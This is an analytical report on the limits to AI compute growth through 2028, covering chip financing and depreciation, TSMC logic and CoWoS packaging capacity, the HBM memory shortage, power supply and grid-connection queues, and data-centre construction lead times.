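How long chips stay valuable is a harder problem. If compute per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, a dollar will buy almost five times as much compute in four years, so in a balanced market a four-year-old chip would rent for about a fifth of its original price. Owners would have to earn most of their money early, and it would be too optimistic to assume constant income for six years. Dubach worries that the falling price of AI output will make older chips unprofitable even sooner, but much of that fall comes from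 better software, which also lets old chips do more work. The rise in chip rents in early 2026 suggests that the shortage has protected owners so far, though that protection would disappear if supply caught up.

Critics also point out that some of the money circulates among the same companies. Chip suppliers guarantee loans to their own customers, and the rating agency Fitch has warned that labs disclose too little for outsiders to judge the risk. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39%, Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48%, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. These sales are only partial evidence of demand, because some of the revenue is rent from the labs. OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue, so in effect its investors pay about half of its rent.

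Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that the demand is real, because its customers' payments nearly cover its costs. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million over the past year, and existing customers are spending about nine times as much as a year ago. Microsoft says demand still exceeds what it can supply, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for some time even if the models stopped improving, as more businesses adopt the existing ones.

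The industry could still build too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. A lab that orders for fourfold growth and gets twofold growth has twice the capacity it needs after one year. It would have to cut its next orders sharply even though its sales had doubled. Money is therefore most likely to slow compute growth through this kind of mismatch, which can happen without a collapse in demand.

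### Figures that would show a turn in 2027

The thresholds below follow from the growth rates above, apart from the one for cash flow, which is a rough judgement.

| Figure | Latest value | What would suggest a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capex guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 | Less than $1 trillion for 2027, which is growth below 1.4× |
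| Their quarterly capex | $210 billion | Less than about $295 billion in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Growth in the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 29% a year | Less than 20% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $50 billion | Still below $60 billion, roughly its missed target, by spring |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth | 47% | Less than 19%, which is a doubling per year |
| Interest on unguaranteed debt for labs' chips | 8.5% | A sharp rise, or deals that fail to find lenders |
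| Rental price of a given chip | Up about 30% in early 2026 | A steady fall |

Rents and interest rates would probably move first. Capex responds late because companies order equipment and sign leases years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

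## Can chip production keep growing?

Money buys more compute only if factories make more chips or better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The mix also shifted to more powerful chips, so the compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Broadcom is growing faster than the market. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI revenue at $16.7 billion for its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia is still much larger. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, including $48 billion on Nvidia's chips, about 1.5 times as much as a year earlier. Both companies only design chips and depend on the same few manufacturers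 to make them.

### How an AI chip is made

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* tracks three components: logic, memory and packaging. A factory prints circuits onto a *wafer*, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts it into pieces called dies. *Logic dies* do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others, makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic. It labels each generation of its process with a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, with smaller numbers for smaller transistors.

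Stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) sit next to the logic dies, holding the model's numbers and delivering them fast enough to keep the logic busy. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Nearly all of it comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

*Advanced packaging* joins the logic and memory on a shared base whose wiring is much finer than a circuit board's. TSMC dominates this step too, with a technology called CoWoS.

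Chip production depends on *lithography*, the printing of circuits with light. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### What limited output in 2025

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but about 12% of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output.

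To estimate the supply of logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre chips by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up for other manufacturers. This gave 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which came to about 600,000 wafers over the year. It measured memory in dollars, using Micron's estimates of market size. It then multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by the logic, memory and packaging it needs, allowing for faulty units and, at Nvidia and AMD, for stockpiles. TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted the supply figures back to match.

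The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared packaging use with capacity, so a share above 90% means that the production lines were nearly full. It compared memory use with sales, and since little besides AI chips uses HBM, the four designers would have bought most of it even if the memory makers had had spare capacity. Costs do suggest a shortage of memory. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components between early 2024 and late 2025, though newer chips also carry more memory.

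AI companies used only 12% of logic chip production, which suggested that they could get much more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Their use could grow about eightfold before they had taken all of that production.

### Logic and packaging at the end of 2026

That room in logic shrank sooner than you would expect from the 12%. In January 2026, TSMC's managers were already calling their own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that both advanced logic and CoWoS were short by July. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

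One reason is that AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete with the newest phones. Another is that AI agents also need ordinary processors to coordinate their work. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agents need one such processor for every AI chip, while chatbots need one for every twelve. Epoch AI's 12% excludes these processors. High-performance computing, a category that includes them, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones brought in 21%. Measured by revenue, taking over all phone chip production would let high-performance computing grow by less than a third.

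AI chips need new logic plants, and TSMC is building them. It has nearly 20 plants under construction, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a transcript of TSMC's October call with investors. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, and new 3-nanometre plants in Taiwan and Arizona are due to start production that year.

Packaging capacity is at least as tight. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and that he would welcome competitors who took on some of the work. By November customers were waiting eight months for packaging, and suppliers expected TSMC to raise the price by up to 20%, according to Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*.

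TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are analysts' estimates that Epoch AI used, and those for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) relayed in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth in the year |
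|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× |

Assuming capacity rises steadily within each year, the number of wafers packaged roughly doubled in both 2025 and 2026, while the compute of the chips sold grew about 2.5× a year. Each packaged wafer therefore carried about 1.3 times as much compute as a year before. If that rate of improvement continues, these plans would allow the compute sold to grow about 2.1× in 2027 and 1.8× in 2028.

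Other companies could raise those figures. The research firm DIGITIMES expects two packaging specialists, ASE and Amkor, to do similar work on 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Much of this work will be on ordinary processors, which leaves more of TSMC's lines for AI chips. Intel will package some of Amazon's chips from 2027 and one of Google's from 2028. An executive quoted in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* says Nvidia is lending billions of dollars to an ASE subsidiary for new capacity.

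Manufacturers can also expand packaging faster than logic production, because new packaging equipment arrives in seven to nine months, while a logic plant takes years to build. DIGITIMES expects customers to want about 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. If capacity rose steadily from 130,000 to 200,000, it would average 165,000, leaving a fairly small shortage of about 15,000 wafers a month.

### The memory shortage

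Memory supply is growing much more slowly. Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reports that the contract price of one standard memory chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

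Memory makers have shifted production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes more wafer area than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. AI companies can outbid almost anyone for the remaining supply, so other buyers have felt the shortage most. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes an Arizona defence contractor whose supplier diverted its servers to a "more important order" days before delivery. Microsoft's Xbox costs a third more than it did a year ago.

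The same article cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that DRAM capacity will grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, or 1.2× a year. AI's supply can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI data centres use half of all DRAM in 2026. If other buyers keep using the same amount, AI's supply can double by 2028, or grow 1.4× a year. If they cut their use by half, it can grow 1.6× a year.

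Both rates are below what the packaging plans allow, so memory looks like the tightest limit on chip output until new plants open in 2028. That limit could loosen, because newer generations of DRAM fit more memory on each wafer and software can be written to use less. Google's announcement in March 2026 of TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces memory use, briefly pushed down memory makers' shares.

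The evidence on memory prices became mixed in the autumn. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that price rises had slowed sharply but that suppliers expected the leading makers to ship 30% to 50% less for two or three quarters. That cut probably applies to smaller customers, since total shipments had been rising slightly. In November the spot price of older DDR4 chips fell about 7% in three weeks while DDR5 kept rising, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання*. The research firm TrendForce lowered its forecast for price rises in 2027, partly because Chinese cloud companies had trimmed their orders. SK Hynix, however, has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029.

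### Lithography

Lithography machines are scarce too, and eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) lists them among the inputs that constrain AI chips. But there is little sign that the shortage is holding back TSMC. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion, because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. In October, it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply but kept to its plans.

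Newcomers are in a worse position. Elon Musk wants to build a "Terafab" with more output than today's whole chip industry, but may struggle to get enough machines. According to an analyst on TSMC's call, ASML announced in July 2026 that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Until then, a chipmaker that wants to expand faster than planned may have to compete for machines that others have already ordered.

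### Why suppliers build less than their customers want

Chip suppliers have raised their investment far less than the companies that buy from them. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* found that the combined planned capital spending of about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment had risen by half since 2024, while the five hyperscalers had tripled theirs. TSMC's capital spending fell from around half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026.

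In July, after that count, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, about 1.5 times what it spent in 2025. Only 10% to 20% of this goes to packaging, testing and related work. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. Analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027, or 1.2 to 1.5 times the 2026 budget. TSMC has also promised another $100 billion for Arizona without giving dates, and Wei said the schedule depends on the market.

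The caution makes sense for TSMC. A lab that has ordered too many chips can order fewer next year, but a chip plant costs billions and runs for decades, so its owner keeps paying for it long after a boom ends. Customers' forecasts are also a poor guide to total demand. If three rival labs each expect to win half the market, they may all be sincere, but together they will order 50% too much. Wei told analysts that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC now sends its own teams to check whether American data centres are being built and will have power.

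TSMC probably also loses less by building too little capacity than by building too much. It makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, so it can expect most customers it can't supply to wait, and Wei says moving to another manufacturer takes about five years. But a long shortage gives customers a reason to help Intel and Samsung catch up.

Memory makers have repeatedly expanded all at once and then seen prices collapse, so they now want customers to share the risk. A Citi analyst quoted in *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* says contracts now run for up to five years and require buyers to pay 25% to 30% in advance, or even to help pay for new factories. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of future supply this way. According to a fund manager, Musk offered to guarantee the financing of new Samsung plants, and Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same.

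Such deals give suppliers less reason to be cautious, so suppliers may well expand faster from 2028 than they now plan. But even with a 30% prepayment, the supplier still bears most of the risk that a customer can't pay the rest.

TSMC's expectations imply only a mild slowdown. In January it forecast that its AI revenue would grow at an annual rate in the mid to high 50s percent over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook was now stronger, without giving a number. If global spending on AI chips grew 57% a year and compute per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the compute sold would grow about 2.3× a year. The packaging and memory figures suggest slower growth in 2027 and 2028.

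### How much better chips can get

The 49% annual gain in compute per dollar has been uneven. Epoch AI finds that it was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting Nvidia's H100, and then rose to roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over. From Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, which is also about 49% a year.

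Compute per dollar can rise without factories producing any more compute. Buyers spent nearly $200 billion on AI chips in 2025, while the components cost the four big designers about $52 billion. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much compute per dollar as the GB300, largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, buyers could afford twice as many of its chips, but TSMC wouldn't package any more wafers. As long as factory capacity is the limit, the gain of about 1.3× a year in compute per packaged wafer matters more than the 49% gain in compute per dollar.

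More expensive memory could slow gains in compute per dollar. At 2025 proportions, doubling the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would make chips about 17% more expensive if designers passed on the increase. If HBM prices rose as steeply as DDR5 prices have, chips would cost about three-quarters more, which would cancel more than a year of those gains. Epoch AI's data series stops at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. The expected increase in packaging prices would add less than 1% to the cost of a chip.

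Smaller transistors now contribute only a modest part of the improvement. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due in 2028, two to three years after its 2-nanometre process. It will fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains allow at most 38% more work from the same area of silicon, or 10% to 15% more a year. TSMC plans to start using ASML's next-generation EUV machines, called High-NA, in 2030.

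Designers also put more silicon into each package. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, called the reticle size. TSMC already makes packages five times that size and is developing ones nine and 14 times that size. Larger packages make each chip faster and shorten the distance data must travel, but they use more logic and memory per chip, so they do little to relieve a shortage of either. They also fit poorly on round wafers. At 14 times the reticle size, fewer than six would fit on a wafer even if no area were wasted. TSMC and others are therefore developing rectangular panels, which waste less material. The Taiwanese company Powertech could start producing on panels in Singapore in 2028.

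Peak arithmetic speed doesn't reflect all the benefits of faster memory and better connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Better hardware may therefore do more to help labs serve customers than to help them enlarge training runs.

Chips also get faster by using less precise numbers. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it needs and typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. The 49% figure leaves out this gain because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. Labs therefore get an additional speedup whenever they learn to train with a less precise format, though Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to spread widely.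 Nvidia's latest chips already support 4-bit numbers. Two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit, and models may stop learning long before that.

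## Can the electricity supply keep growing?

A finished chip is useless until a data centre has the electricity to run it. The power a group of chips needs is:

power = number of chips × rated watts per chip × overhead

The overhead covers everything on the site except the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI uses a factor of 2.5, which fits the finding in its *AI energy use* that the AI chips draw about 40% of a site's power.

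An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so a million of them need 1,000,000 × 700 × 2.5 watts, or 1.75 gigawatts (GW). That is probably a little high, because Epoch AI calculated the 2.5 factor for newer servers, Nvidia's GB200 systems. Each chip in those servers has a rated power of 1,200 watts but does about as much computing as 2.5 H100s. Matching a million H100s therefore takes about 400,000 of the newer chips. With the same factor, they need 1.2 GW, about as much as 313,000 American homes use at peak.

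According to Epoch AI, computing per watt improves about 40% a year for the leading AI chips and 26% a year for a wider set. If the compute sold grows 2.5× a year and computing per watt grows 1.4×, the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8× a year. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that efficiency at the biggest sites also improves about 1.4× a year.

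Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The table projects that figure forward under three of the earlier assumptions about the stock of chips. In all three cases, new chips need 1.2 GW per million H100-equivalents in 2025, and this falls by a factor of 1.4 each year after that.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
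|---|---|---|---|
| Additions of compute keep growing 2.5× a year | 60 GW | 110 GW | 200 GW |
| The yearly factor falls to 2× | 55 GW | 85 GW | 130 GW |
| Spending on chips stops rising | 45 GW | 65 GW | 85 GW |

### What the forecasts imply

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the best-known projections. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, released in November, projects that the electricity use of all data centres will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The world has about 120 GW of data centre capacity and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

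That comes to about 90 GW for AI over four years, or 22 GW a year. In the table, power grows by 17 to 19 GW a year if spending on chips stops rising. If compute additions keep growing 2.5× a year, it grows by about 90 GW in 2028 alone. So if the IEA is right, compute growth is about to slow a lot.

The IEA's figures may be too low. It estimated that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while Epoch AI's chip counts imply that AI's power needs roughly doubled. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Epoch AI assumes that every chip sold is running at full capacity. The IEA's projection is also a scenario based on governments' firm policies, including those not yet in force (Evans, 2026, in *IEA*). It already allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging, so it isn't evidence that electricity would cause the slowdown.

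Forecasts based on the growth of AI itself have tended to rise. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, put American AI's power demand at about 5 GW, growing to more than 50 GW by 2030 (T&D World, *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*). Less than a year later, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave 100 GW for 2030 if the trend continues. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a RAND forecast of 68 GW worldwide in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. The 2027 figure now looks low compared with the table's first row.

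### Yearly energy and peak power

The world can easily generate 1,000 TWh a year for data centres. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects total demand to grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would then use 3% of the total and account for about a tenth of the increase.

But electricity has to arrive when and where people use it. Grid companies build enough power stations and lines to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A region can therefore have plenty of energy over a year and still be unable to connect a new customer whose demand would overload one line on the hottest afternoon in August. Data centres also reserve more capacity than they use. 1,000 TWh a year is an average of 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW of capacity that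 the IEA expects by then.

Supplying very large sites is a separate problem. If trends continue, training the largest models could take 10 GW by 2030, more than the biggest American power station produces (about 7 GW) or the country's highest-capacity transmission lines carry over long distances (6 to 7 GW). AI training also causes sudden swings in demand, because thousands of chips start and stop together. The IEA describes one block of a data centre whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, according to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*. Gas turbines can't respond that fast, so such sites need batteries or other storage even when they have enough power on average.

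### The queue for a grid connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. Before a grid operator connects a new power station or a large customer, it simulates the grid at peak demand to see which lines and transformers would overload. It then estimates the cost of upgrading them, and the applicant decides whether to go ahead. Operators take applications in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative requests, or several requests for one project. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects further back in the queue. The upgrade bill for one 242-megawatt wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

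Long queues of requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to how much will be built. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests filed since 2000. In October 2025, data centres were asking the main Texas grid for 143.5 GW, although demand on that grid had never exceeded 85.9 GW.

The median wait for power stations, from connection request to operation, rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a wait of more than 55 months for requests above 200 megawatts. If a connection needs a new transmission line, the line alone takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to the IEA. Estimates of the wait for a transformer range from two or three years in *The IEA Weighs in* to four or five in NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

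Generating capacity is also becoming scarce, which Works in Progress plays down. PJM, the largest American grid, couldn't buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand, and the Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. The two problems are connected because many of the power stations that would fill the gap are stuck in the same sort of queue.

### Ways around the queue

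The next table compares the main options for a one-gigawatt site, which costs about $38 billion to build. The costs in the table are based on illustrative round prices of $3 million per megawatt for gas generators and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. Lost income is based on Dylan Patel's range of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for renting out a gigawatt of AI capacity.

| Option | Wait | Extra cost per gigawatt |
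|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | About 4½ years, more with a new line | $0.4 billion at the wind farm's rate, an extreme case |
| On-site gas | Months with turbines in hand, about 5 years for a new order | $3.9 billion to $5.1 billion |
| Four hours of batteries, with new solar or wind | 1 to 5 years for the solar or wind plant | $0.8 billion for the batteries |
| Cutting use for 22 hours a year | No wait for new lines if the grid operator agrees | $25 million to $38 million a year in lost rent |
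| Splitting a training run over 23 sites | The wait at each smaller site | About $40 million for the network |

Developers have used on-site gas to get power quickly. xAI's first data centre in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky says xAI brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days.

Few companies can repeat that, because turbines are scarce. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reports that worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and that a company needs seven to ten years to develop a new model. It also reports that at least 12 manufacturers have large orders for American data centres, among them South Korea's Doosan, which is supplying about 2 GW to xAI. Companies can instead use fuel cells, which make electricity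 from gas without burning it, but these cost more than turbines.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts this spare capacity at 30% to 70% of demand, which is why the table's cost for gas is so high. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 developers had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to American data centres. In April the IEA had counted only 5.6 GW of on-site capacity under construction, and it expected 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. That would cover at most 30% of the growth it projects for AI.

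Batteries mostly supplement other power sources. They smooth out sudden swings and can power a site through a peak in demand, but they run out after a few hours. Small nuclear reactors are further off. Data centre operators have conditional agreements for 45 GW of them, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements don't guarantee that the reactors will be built.

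The existing American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their use at peak hours, giving up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, or about 22 hours at full power. The lost rent would be tiny compared with the cost of waiting for more power. But Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Grid operators would have to change their rules, and customers would have to accept interruptions. The gain is also available only once, and at 2.5× growth in compute additions, the world's new AI chips in 2028 alone would need more than 76 GW.

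### Training one model at many sites

A lab that can't find 10 gigawatts in one place could split a training run across two dozen sites with 400 megawatts each. Epoch AI sketched such a run with 23 sites beside American gas plants that have spare capacity, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Every site would hold a full copy of the model. In each training step, the sites would process different parts of a batch of text, work out how the model's parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step.

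Processing a batch would take 4.8 seconds and combining the results 0.22 seconds. The signal's journey around the network takes 0.024 of the 0.22 seconds, and sending the data for a model of 72 trillion parameters takes most of the rest. The run would therefore take at most 5% longer, or five extra days for a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

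The case for splitting a 10 GW training run across sites rests on calculation, and nobody has done it at close to that size. The nearest precedents Epoch AI cites are Google's training of Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings and an Nvidia test with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning should be easier to split than pre-training, because the chips spend most of their time generating attempts and exchange less data. Splitting a run means no single site has to supply all the power, but the run still needs 10 GW in total, and developers must get permits and deal with neighbours at each extra site.

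### Can buyers simply pay more?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on American compute. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and says the country's energy system isn't equipped for such growth. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026 already face delays or cancellation, which it blames on a lack of power equipment.

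The opposing argument is that electricity costs so little compared with chips that AI companies can outbid almost anyone for it. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 TWh, which costs $0.7 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Equipment, buildings and running costs come to about $7.7 billion a year on the earlier assumptions, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 9%. A six-month delay in getting power would cost far more, at $5 billion to $7.5 billion in lost rent. A full set of on-site generators would cost about the same or less.

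This argument is convincing for a single company but less so for the whole industry, because offering more for turbines doesn't increase the supply until manufacturers expand their factories. Until then, AI companies have to outbid other buyers for equipment or use less convenient alternatives. This is easier with electricity than with memory chips, because data centres account for only about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand and there are several ways to generate power.

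Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, predicted that power would be the first limit, followed by chip production. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The record so far supports the later view. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and should reach about 50 GW when complete. Difficulty getting electricity has delayed many projects and made some more expensive, but the total has still grown very quickly.

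### The United States and China

China has far more room to add data centres. It connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. The ratio overstates China's advantage, because 83% of the new capacity was wind and solar, which run at full output only part of the time. But the IEA expects China's yearly electricity demand to rise by about 2,600 TWh by 2030. *Powering Data* (Kim et al., 2026) puts the electricity use of Chinese data centres at 100 TWh in 2024. Even a tenfold increase would account for only about a third of the expected growth in demand.

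American data centres used 180 TWh in the same year, just over 4% of the country's electricity, compared with 1.1% in China. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity demand will rise by close to 2% a year, and data centres should account for about half of the increase, as reported in Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Their half would add only about 43 TWh each year, enough to supply 5 GW around the clock.

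China also has direct-current lines that can carry more than 10 GW, and it makes more transformers and switchgear than any other country, including much of what American data centres need. For now, it has power for far more AI chips than it can get. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

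## How much does construction time slow growth?

Large data centres and chip plants take years to build, even with enough money, chips and electricity. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that these construction times would soon slow the growth of compute. According to GATE, an economic model, the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, but Edelman and Ho doubt that investors would take such a risk. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

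They expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next increase. Each step is larger than the last and takes longer to build, so investors wait longer for results and growth slows, even if every step pays off.

The table gives their estimates of *lead time*, which they count from planning a project to deploying the AI model it produces.

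| What the lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

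From these figures, Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They assumed that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The forecast covers all of a lab's compute, and they thought training runs could still grow 5× a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of it.

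The rule seems to imply a delay of less than five years. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the next one takes a year longer and the one after that two years longer, $15 billion becomes $1 trillion in late 2033, about two and a half years later than otherwise. The article is also inconsistent about the rule, because it later gives the increase in lead time as eight months per tenfold and describes four months as plausible.

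### When a long lead time slows growth

A long lead time delays growth but doesn't slow it by itself. If every site took two years to build and developers started 1.8× as much capacity each year as the year before, finished capacity would also grow 1.8× a year, with a two-year delay. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if developers wait for the results of each expansion before starting the next.

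Suppose developers don't wait for results, and their orders grow by a factor *g* each year. If each tenfold increase adds *c* years to the lead time, finished capacity takes 1/log *g* + *c* years to grow tenfold. The table shows the resulting yearly growth.

| Growth in orders | Growth in finished capacity if each tenfold adds 4 months | 8 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× a year | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
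| 3× a year | 2.6× | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| 4× a year | 3.2× | 2.7× | 2.4× |

Longer lead times slow growth most when orders are growing fast, because fast-growing buyers reach the next tenfold increase sooner. If developers also wait for results before ordering more, growth slows further with every step.

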